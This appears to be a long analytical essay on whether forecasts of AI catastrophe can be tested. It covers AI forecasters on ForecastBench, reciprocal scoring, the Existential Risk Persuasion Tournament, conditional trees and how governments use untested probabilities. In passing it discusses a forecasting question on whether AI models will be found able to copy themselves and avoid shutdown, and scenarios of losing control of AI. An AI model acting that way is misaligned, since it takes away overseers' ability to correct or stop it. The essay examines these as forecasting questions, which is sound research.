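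The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction sites. The institute considers these questions the better test of judgment because they often concern one-off events.

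Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast* (2026). The human scores come from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Much of their accuracy in the original tournaments came from teamwork and updating. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for fall 2026.

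Good Judgment also suspects some AI systems of copying. Each question from a prediction site comes with the site's current price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 sets of forecasts with those prices. In 442 cases, the forecasts did significantly worse than simply repeating a market price would have. Once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, none did reliably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and the superforecasters had seen the prices too.

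Copying a prediction market's price is a sensible way to forecast an election, but it is no help in forecasting a catastrophe in 2100. Traders have little reason to bet on an outcome that won't pay them for decades, or that nobody would survive to collect on.

Evidence for AI forecasters also comes from outside ForecastBench. Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock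 Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close.

AI systems have therefore roughly matched the best human forecasters, but on the kind of question where those forecasters had already shown skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean toward short-range subjects with plenty of data, while the longer-range ones have not yet resolved. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to stress this, but the same limit applies to the track record of the superforecasters it employs.

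AI forecasters seem to share the superforecasters' weakness on AI. They also gave a 5% chance that a Millennium Prize Problem would be solved in 2026. Alexander calls AI an "anomaly", a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One estimated a 7% chance and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. Alexander found the agreement encouraging, but three forecasters who reason alike can all be wrong, and the answer won't be known until 2040.

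Alexander then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centers. People who share his worries about AI have put much money and effort into securing one. The two systems gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. Alexander decided that the question was probably outside what the systems are good at, and noted that AI experts had beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI before. He admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject AI forecasters the first time they seriously challenged his worldview.

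## Whether estimates for 2100 can be checked before then

Some researchers, Tetlock among them, have tried to score things that people can observe long before 2100. They have paid forecasters to predict one another's answers and have looked for events before 2030 that ought to change people's minds about 2100.

### A plan for tournaments on existential risk

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed a new kind of tournament for dangers that could end humanity. They started from a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Organizers can score a question about next year's AI benchmarks exactly, but its connection to human extinction is debatable, and nobody can score a question about extinction itself in time.

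One proposal for distant questions is to use "silver-standard" measures, which reward forecasters for predicting other forecasters' judgments. Actual outcomes would remain the gold standard. When organizers asked about an event decades away, they would also ask what another skilled team would say about it, and could tell forecasters within days how well they had predicted that team's answer.

They also wanted to reward explanations that made readers' forecasts more accurate. Suppose a reader moves from 30% to 50% on an event that then happens. Her squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25, so the explanation would score 0.24. An explanation that made forecasts less accurate would get a negative score. The method is attractive, but nobody can calculate the score until the outcome is known, so it can't show before then whether an argument about 2100 improved anyone's forecast.

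Karger and colleagues wrote that silver-standard measures deserve credibility only if they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or predict real outcomes. In their hypothetical example, the whole program cut a 10% risk of extinction to 5.7%, while ordinary expert advice cut it to 8%, but they called these figures guesswork. They also argued that the program would be worthwhile even if it improved foresight only one to five years ahead, a much less ambitious goal than validating estimates for 2100.

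### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Their main silver-standard measure was reciprocal scoring, which works as follows:

1. Organizers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into teams that can't communicate with each other.
2. Each forecaster tries to predict the median answer of the other team.
3. Once both teams have answered, the organizers pay each forecaster more the closer she came.

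In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) use an example to explain how rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can produce honest estimates. Three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modeling. Any of these outcomes is stable, since nobody gains by changing her answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of them, Anna, always does the serious modeling, the other two can win only by matching her, and the surest way to do that is to do the same work.

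This argument assumes that people who work hard on a question expect other hard workers to reach the same answer. The assumption may be reasonable for pandemic deaths but is doubtful for AI, where estimates from people who have studied the subject for years differ by a factor of 100 or more. A forecaster who has concluded that the risk is 20% will earn more by answering 1% if she expects the other team to say 1%.

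The mathematical version has the same weakness. In the researchers' model, each forecaster gets evidence equal to the true answer θ plus random error, which shrinks with more effort. Forecasters who want to be close both to the truth and to one another do best by reporting what their own evidence suggests, and their average lands near θ. But the model assumes that the errors center on zero. If everyone has read the same misleading reports, their evidence and answers will center on θ + *b*, where *b* is the shared bias. They will collect the same payments as before, and more effort will bring their answers closer to θ + *b*, not to θ.

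Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using knowledge they don't expect the other team to have. The researchers propose using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams should work for an overlooked article, which anyone can recognize as relevant once they find it. They help less with an argument that only a few people find convincing, and much of the case for AI risk consists of such arguments.

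### The tests on weather, oil and Covid-19

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on ten questions that closed at the end of that month, on topics such as vaccinations, oil prices and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups. The first group could win money for forecasts close to the actual outcome, and the second for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third group, they drew the winners at random.

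Lower scores are better, and zero is the average of the random-prize group. The median scores were −0.53 for people paid to predict the outcome, −0.52 for people paid to predict the superforecasters' answers, and −0.34 for the rest. On a second measure, which also counted how well people judged their own uncertainty, predicting the outcome worked slightly better. So over a few weeks, on subjects with plenty of data, people forecast almost as well when they try to predict good forecasters' answers as when they try to predict the outcome.

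The second test was closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year and the next. They also estimated how many would die if the government immediately introduced each of 11 policies, such as a mask mandate, or either of two combinations of policies. Nobody can observe the deaths under a policy that was never introduced, so these estimates can't be scored in the ordinary way. After two weeks of working without contact with each other, the teams ranked the policies in a very similar order, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

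The rankings are hard to check, though some later research agreed with them. The forecasters ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last, and a study of 114 European regions also found that restrictions on large gatherings did relatively little. But the forecasters ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. The researchers point out that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

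In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021), Alexander was excited by the method but wrote that he wouldn't be too impressed even by close agreement with the research. When he looked into Covid policies himself, he found the paper that seemed best and adopted its results. Two teams of clever people could easily do the same, and would then agree with each other and with the paper even if the paper was wrong.

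The forecasts of total deaths can be checked, and they were much too low. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September. The actual 2020 figure was near the upper quarter of the range they considered plausible, so that miss wasn't extreme. The policy rankings could still be right, but the forecasters who agreed so well on them had collectively underestimated the pandemic. In the 2022 proposal, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions."

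Alexander also described a way for prediction markets on distant events to pay out early. If the question were whether the United States will have a larger economy than China in 2100, traders in 2095 would bet on the outcome, traders in 2090 would bet on the 2095 price, and so on back to the present. Nobody would have to wait more than five years for their money. He wasn't sure that this would differ much from an ordinary market, where people can already sell their contracts early. If the question were human extinction, nobody could collect on the final market, so every earlier price would be a guess about later opinion that no final payout could correct.

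### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute put much of the plan into practice in the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and existential risk in general. Over four stages, they made forecasts, wrote their reasons and revised both in discussion with teammates. The organizers used reciprocal scoring for questions about the distant future and offered prizes for explanations that persuaded other people.

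| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

(Medians. A catastrophe here kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years.)

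According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points. The ratio between their estimates, though, was almost as large for extinction from nuclear war as for AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger suggested that this kind of pattern could come from different beliefs about how fragile the world is. If so, part of the dispute about AI is about the world's fragility, and evidence about AI systems may not settle it.

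Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the organizers paid people for being persuasive. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing the evidence. They think it makes more sense if people mostly look for support for their existing beliefs when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme long-run but not short-run forecasts, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

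Overestimating how many people share one's worry about AI is better evidence of bias than giving extreme long-range forecasts, because it is a mistake the organizers could check. An unbiased person who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it surpasses people would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

### Effort, anchoring and wording

Participants offered a simpler explanation, that poor discussions had kept people from persuading each other. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then often waited more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Most of his dozen or so teammates used anonymous usernames. Another wanted calls and live chat because he doubted that anyone could settle such complicated questions in comment threads. A superforecaster complained that the organizers had spread the debate over 59 questions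 when he wanted to concentrate on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Some participants also gave impossible answers, such as a higher chance that something would happen by 2030 than by 2050.

The sample may also have been unusual. According to one reader's account of the report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% estimate therefore comes from people willing to spend months on a tournament about human extinction, many of them from a movement concerned about it. Experts in general might give a different figure.

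The organizers also showed participants earlier estimates of AI risk, which may have pulled their forecasts toward those numbers, an effect called anchoring. Four of the seven estimates on the list were 5%. One reader suspected that this had drawn the experts up to their median of 3%, and that superforecasters were better at resisting it. A participant who had put the risk at 22% suspected that anchoring had instead held forecasts down, because people took figures of around 10% as the most pessimistic respectable view and didn't want to go higher. To find out who was right, the organizers would need forecasts from similar people who hadn't seen the list.

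When members of the public were asked for odds instead of percentages and given different examples, their median estimate of the risk of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller among experts, who already had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but another reader pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the results enormously. A change of that size would be much larger than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters.

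### Two tests of whom to trust

The XPT used reciprocal scoring, which asks participants to predict other people's answers, in the hope of showing whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

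A good reciprocal score partly measures how common someone's views are. People tend to assume that others agree with them, so participants with common opinions have an advantage at predicting the group. The low estimates from the top fifth of scorers are therefore weaker support for the lower figure than a skeptic might think, although this advantage can't fully explain why those estimates were so far below the median.

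A participant's accuracy on questions that have since closed is a more direct test, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that it had almost no connection with beliefs about long-term risk. Less worried participants have better reciprocal scores, but they have not been more accurate on the questions resolved so far. Under the standard in the 2022 proposal, a silver-standard measure must be shown to predict outcomes, so reciprocal scores are not yet a good reason to prefer 0.088% to 0.38%, or either of them to 3%.

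### Bringing the two sides together

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute gave participants a better chance to persuade each other by having fewer of them work for longer, on AI alone. This was the 22-person project that traced much of the disagreement to timing. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 worried participants were all domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

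By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well, but the skeptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't the reason for the change. The institute had chosen people because they disagreed strongly, so these figures don't show how opinion is distributed outside the project. But they weaken the idea that the XPT failed to change minds only because participants didn't try hard enough.

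The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would usually resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the best cruxes would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of participants by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

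One of the strongest cruxes was the question already described, whether evaluators will find by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The skeptics' figures in this table are real, but the worried person's are invented, apart from the starting 25%. The invented figures make the question about as informative as the institute's.

| | Skeptic | Worried person | Gap in percentage points | Worried person's figure divided by skeptic's |
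|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 | 250 |
| Chance of the finding by 2030 | 1% | 40% | | |
| Chance of catastrophe if evaluators find it | 1% | 28% | 27.0 | 28 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.09% | 23% | 22.9 | 253 |

The fourth row can be calculated from the others with the same averaging rule that showed the mistake in Hickman's example. For the skeptic in this table, the result is (0.1% − 1% × 1%) ÷ 99%, or about 0.09%.

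If evaluators find these abilities, both people will become more worried and the gap in percentage points will grow, but the ratio of the worried person's estimate to the skeptic's will fall from 250 to 28. If evaluators don't find them, the gap will shrink by two points and the ratio will hardly change. Averaging the two people's probabilities gives about a 20% chance that evaluators will find the abilities, and an expected gap of 23.7 points, about 1.2 less than now. The skeptic also has little reason to wait for 2030, since she is 99% sure that her estimate will fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

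An outsider could learn more from the result than either participant. The finding is 40 times as likely on the worried person's view as on the skeptic's (40% against 1%), so if evaluators make it, an outsider who had trusted both equally should trust the worried person much more about what AI can do. If evaluators find nothing, the outsider should move toward the skeptic, but only by a factor of about 1.7 (99% against 60%). In either case, the outsider would still have to decide how strongly being right about 2030 suggests being right about 2100, which the institute calls an open question.

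### Looking for better questions

The participants may not have found the right questions. In the 2022 proposal, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggested searching for them with conditional trees, which start from a distant outcome and branch according to earlier events. Their example branches first on whether AI will score above 70% on a programming test by 2030, then on whether the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045. With the probabilities they invented for it, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 is about 13% if AI passes the programming test and 1.4% if it doesn't. Whether the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series would be a useless question, because the risk is the same either way.

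McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on the risk that AI will cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions about possible events. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the risk.

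The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on the size of the change in someone's estimate and the chance that it will happen. An event therefore scores poorly if it almost certainly won't occur or would barely change the estimate. They expressed each score as a percentage of the maximum possible value, which would come from learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction.

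Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. This is a clear improvement, but from a very low base, since the best question from the sites scored 0.28%. The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and people failing to respond effectively, scored 6.34% and runs until 2050. The best new question resolving by 2030, which scored 3.55%, is whether AI systems will take basic freedoms away from many people, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year, or by keeping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

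Both questions are about whether serious harm has already happened. The answers would be informative, but a government that waited for them before acting would act late. If the harm doesn't occur, as the skeptical forecasters expect, their estimates will barely change.

The scores are also based on only eight people's guesses, some made very quickly, about tiny probabilities and their own future reactions. People may not revise their beliefs as they expect to. McCaslin and colleagues suggest returning to the forecasters as the questions begin to resolve in 2030 to check whether their beliefs changed as they had predicted.

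### Updates since 2022

Newer surveys also allow a check on whether superforecasters' answers are consistent over time. In a follow-up to the XPT, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI or similarly transformative AI arrived by 2070. In spring 2026, the LEAP superforecasters gave an 80% chance of agreed AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it comes, which implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. Multiplying that by the earlier 1% gives an extinction risk of at least 0.4%, nearly double the 0.225%, before counting AGI that arrives later.

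This calculation is rough because the two surveys involved different people and definitions. But a superforecaster who still accepts the 1% and now expects AGI by mid-century should either have raised her overall estimate or be able to explain why AGI now seems safer. The check can reveal an estimate that someone has forgotten to update.

The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to find out whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views of long-term risk from everyone else, and hopes to repeat the comparison for 2050.

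If the participants with the best reciprocal scores in 2022 are also the most accurate about 2030, that will be evidence for using reciprocal scoring on questions about eight years ahead. So far its measured success covers a few weeks. Applying it to 2100 would still mean assuming that the same people stay reliable for another 70 years. Some of the 2030 questions are about catastrophes, but most of those forecasts were very low, so if no catastrophe happens, the results will barely separate one forecaster from another. For now, the methods have made the disagreement about AI catastrophe much clearer, especially how much of it is about timing, but they haven't shown which side is closer to the truth.

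## What an untested probability may be used for in policy

Governments have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can check a risk estimate for 2100. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs better support for the probabilities it uses than a private forecaster does, because it can force people to abide by its decisions.

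### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor write that someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because anyone can ignore them. But a government that acts on a forecast has to explain it to the public, and it can get that explanation only from the forecaster. They base this on the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a restriction on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The restriction would immediately harm companies and researchers who benefit from these models, and the government could tell them only that it guards against a speculative future danger.

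A forecaster's track record doesn't solve this problem, because she earned it on other questions. The owner of a business that depends on open models could accept that she was right about Greece and the euro and still reasonably reject her estimate of AI extinction. This argument applies even if the estimate is right, but it doesn't stop companies from using such forecasts in their own decisions. For policy, Narayanan and Kapoor want every forecast to come with a clear account of the process and evidence behind it. They praise the XPT for providing one, and think governments should ignore surveys that just report researchers' average answers.

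If governments applied the principle strictly, they would have to ignore many warnings they now take seriously. One reader of the essay imagined a large share of national security specialists putting the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons in 2025 at around 5%. Officials would be foolish to dismiss that estimate, even though the specialists couldn't derive it from past cases either. The specialists could, however, point to existing weapons and recorded threats, which citizens can examine for themselves. The principle is more convincing as a demand for reasons than for a proven number. Carlsmith's report gives reasons for worrying about AI, which people can read and dispute without trusting his 5%.

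### Multiplying a guess by an enormous loss

Cost-benefit analysis weighs a risk by multiplying its probability by the size of the loss. Officials may not care whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 0.01%, since both sound low, but the difference can change the decision.

Suppose a restriction on AI would cost the world $10 trillion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, and the government values preventing one death at $5 million.

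| | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths without the restriction | 80 million | 800,000 |
| Expected deaths it prevents | 8 million | 80,000 |
| Value of preventing them | $40 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| Cost of the restriction | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |

The restriction breaks even if the risk of extinction from AI is 0.25%. It is worth four times its cost at 1% and a twenty-fifth at 0.01%. In the XPT, the median superforecaster put the risk at 0.38%, which would justify the restriction. The superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers put it at 0.088%, which wouldn't. Nobody has shown which figure is more accurate, so the government would be deciding whether to spend $10 trillion based on a guess.

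Some people also count the lives of everyone who might ever be born. If extinction would prevent ten trillion future lives, the restriction breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 500,000, and at a risk of 0.01% its benefit is fifty times its cost. Almost any other precaution against extinction would pass the same test. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely he is to exist, because the possible reward is infinite. They think policymakers are fairly resistant to arguments that rely on infinite stakes, but worry that even a 1% risk to billions of living people could seem to justify stopping AI development.

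Another reader replied that acting on a small chance of a terrible loss is often right, and gave the example that nobody would want a critical part of a nuclear power plant to have a one in 10,000 chance of breaking. That is true, though engineers can test such parts. The reader also pointed out that Yudkowsky thinks extinction is likely, so his case for restrictions doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio co-wrote, makes the general argument that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. It notes that opinions on the probability vary, and relies on scenarios in which people lose control of AI.

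*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what chance of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for the faster economic growth AI might bring. The answer is a threshold, like the 0.25% in the example. Officials could act without settling which estimate was right if every credible one fell on the same side of the threshold, but estimates of AI risk are too far apart for this to help much. The paper's illustrative scenarios run from less than 0.01%, which it associates with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to about 70%, which it associates with Kokotajlo.

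The example also depends on a second untested number, the assumption that the restriction would cut the risk by a tenth.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. If they are right about the increase, the restriction in the example is a bad idea whatever the risk is. But the predicted increase is also a forecast about an event with no past cases, and they left the argument for it to a later essay.

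Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, thought that someone who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that restricting AI is a mistake, or that it is the right choice. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander asked whether the policies should also do enough good if the risk is high. Better security for computer networks, for example, would clearly be useful if the risk is negligible, but might not be enough if it is high. Another reader had the opposite complaint, that the essay hardly accounts for the downsides of restricting AI, which could be enormous.

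Narayanan and Kapoor also write that anyone who relies on the XPT should prefer the superforecasters' estimates to the AI experts', because past research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. This reasoning depends on skill carrying over from other subjects, an assumption they reject elsewhere in the essay. Their advice also favors the lower estimates. They then warn that even the superforecasters may have vastly overestimated the risk, but don't mention that the superforecasters may have underestimated it.

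In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor defend their focus on why risk estimates might be too high. They argue that people who cite high estimates to support laws that limit freedom have to justify those numbers and answer the charge that they are inflated. If anyone used low estimates to argue for restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor would want to examine the reasons for underestimation just as carefully.

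This is a fair rule for deciding who has to make a case, but it can't establish how large the risk is. A court acquits a defendant when prosecutors fail to prove guilt, but the acquittal doesn't show that he is innocent. Similarly, if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, that may be a reason not to pass a law based on it, but it doesn't show that the law is unnecessary, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor go on to claim.

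The rule also assumes that only the restriction needs to be justified. For new medicines, governments instead require companies to show that a product is safe before they sell it. Someone who believes that AI developers are exposing everyone to serious danger will think the developers owe the public a justification. Who should have to justify themselves is partly a question of values, so no forecasting record could settle it.

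### The confidence behind a probability

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, explain more precisely what an untested estimate lacks. An analyst's confidence in a probability is how sound she believes the basis for it to be. They divide confidence into three parts:

- how far the estimate rests on reliable evidence about the case, as opposed to what the analyst assumed beforehand
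- how much reasonable people disagree about it
- how much it is likely to change with further study

Two estimates of 1% can therefore justify different decisions. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of collapsing this year, a collapse would cause $10 billion in damage, and repairs that remove the danger cost $50 million. Engineers got the 1% from the records of hundreds of similar dams, and no inspection would improve the estimate. The expected loss is $100 million, so the government should repair the dam now.

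A second dam has a new design. Engineers think there is a 10% chance that it has a serious flaw. If it does, it has a 10% chance of collapsing this year, and otherwise it is safe. The overall risk is again 1%, but a week-long inspection costing $1 million would reveal any flaw. Inspecting first costs about $8 million on average, including possible repairs and a possible collapse during that week. The government should therefore inspect the second dam before spending $50 million on it.

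Presidents have treated probability and confidence separately. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons program. But his analysts couldn't find the program's other parts, so he gave the judgment with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike because his policy on preemptive attacks required an imminent threat. The reactor was also years away from producing material for a bomb, which left time to learn more.

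Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA team searching for him put the chance that he was in the compound at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. President Obama first asked for more information. He approved the raid after intelligence officials had run out of practical ways to get it, when further delay would have given the people inside more time to leave. Obama had weaker evidence and less agreement among his advisers than Bush had, but he acted because waiting no longer had much value.

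These cases complicate Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. If they are right that hardly any evidence could change people's estimates of AI risk much, officials gain little by waiting for better numbers, so the third part of confidence counts against delay. Friedman and Zeckhauser similarly observe that the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030 is highly speculative, but that further study may not clarify it in time to be useful.

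Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive have changed much more. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median date in a large survey of experts moved 13 years closer, to 2047, in one year. A law based on the previous estimate would soon have needed revision.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether officials respond to these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals three hypothetical decisions, such as whether to raid a compound where hostages had a 60% or 75% chance of being held, and randomly varied what analysts said about their confidence. When further study could change the estimate, officials' support for gathering more information averaged between 5.2 and 5.3 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When further study was unlikely to help, support averaged 4.3 if the analysts mostly agreed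 and 5.0 if they disagreed.

So disagreement made officials hesitate even when they had little to gain by waiting. Something similar could happen with AI, although answers to short written scenarios are limited evidence of what officials would do under real pressure. In an earlier article, Friedman and Zeckhauser argued that statements of confidence are most useful when they show officials how much a probability might change.

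### How official reports and companies use the estimates

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment for governments, describes the risk of losing control over AI mainly in words rather than numbers. It lists human extinction as a possible outcome but says that a loss of control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. It acknowledges that researchers have described paths to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". It also says that expert opinion on losing control within several years "varies greatly", with some experts considering it implausible and others likely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeats that assessment and calls for better ways to measure the risk, including by estimating the chance that each main strategy for controlling AI would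 work.

The following year's edition of the safety report gave forecasts from experts and superforecasters, but on nearer-term questions. It reported a pilot study on whether AI could soon compress six years of AI progress into two. The median AI expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The report warned that researchers can't reliably predict when particular abilities will appear, and one forecast it cited was too slow. The median expert forecast was that AI would score 55% on FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030, but AI had passed both scores by September 2026.

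The Forecasting Research Institute says it has had a more direct influence. Its head, Josh Rosenberg, wrote in 2026 that its research had informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will put in place as its models become more capable. He also said the institute had advised senior US national security officials and informed research at British and American agencies. He wrote that he couldn't share many of the details, and he didn't say which companies had used which forecasts or which safety thresholds had changed as a result.

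Several reports for policymakers cite the Forecasting Research Institute's work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, cited the institute's XPT when it invited proposals for better AI benchmarks. The tournament's participants had expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks did little to explain their disagreements about AI's impact. This was a good use of the forecasts because the grantmaker didn't have to decide whose estimate of extinction risk was right.

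One critic suspected that the institute had made companies' policies worse by passing on superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk. Rosenberg replied that its work in this area was mostly about biological and cybersecurity risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree. If so, the companies were using narrower forecasts than p(doom), but outsiders can't check how much those forecasts mattered. The secrecy is a bigger problem when the institute advises governments, because citizens can't dispute a forecast they haven't seen.

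### Estimates that people can check sooner

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects as a basis for lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption. Forecasts about biological weapons fall between those forecasts and p(doom). In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median estimate was 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

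*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* multiplies an untested probability by a loss. If AI enabled many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also to plan an attack, the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage, which implies that such an epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people on average. Five superforecasters and six specialists who reviewed the work reached similar medians, though all of them were very uncertain. The result is still a guess, but readers can challenge each part, and researchers can test some parts.

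To test whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 of them eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those who had only the internet, 6.6% completed all three of the most important tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who could also use language models. These percentages represent about five people and four people, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025.

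Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected forecasts of the trial's results beforehand. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, their median was 0.7%. These estimates remain untested, but a government wouldn't have to rely on them. It could require stronger safeguards once a trial found a large benefit from AI, and the affected companies could examine the trial themselves.

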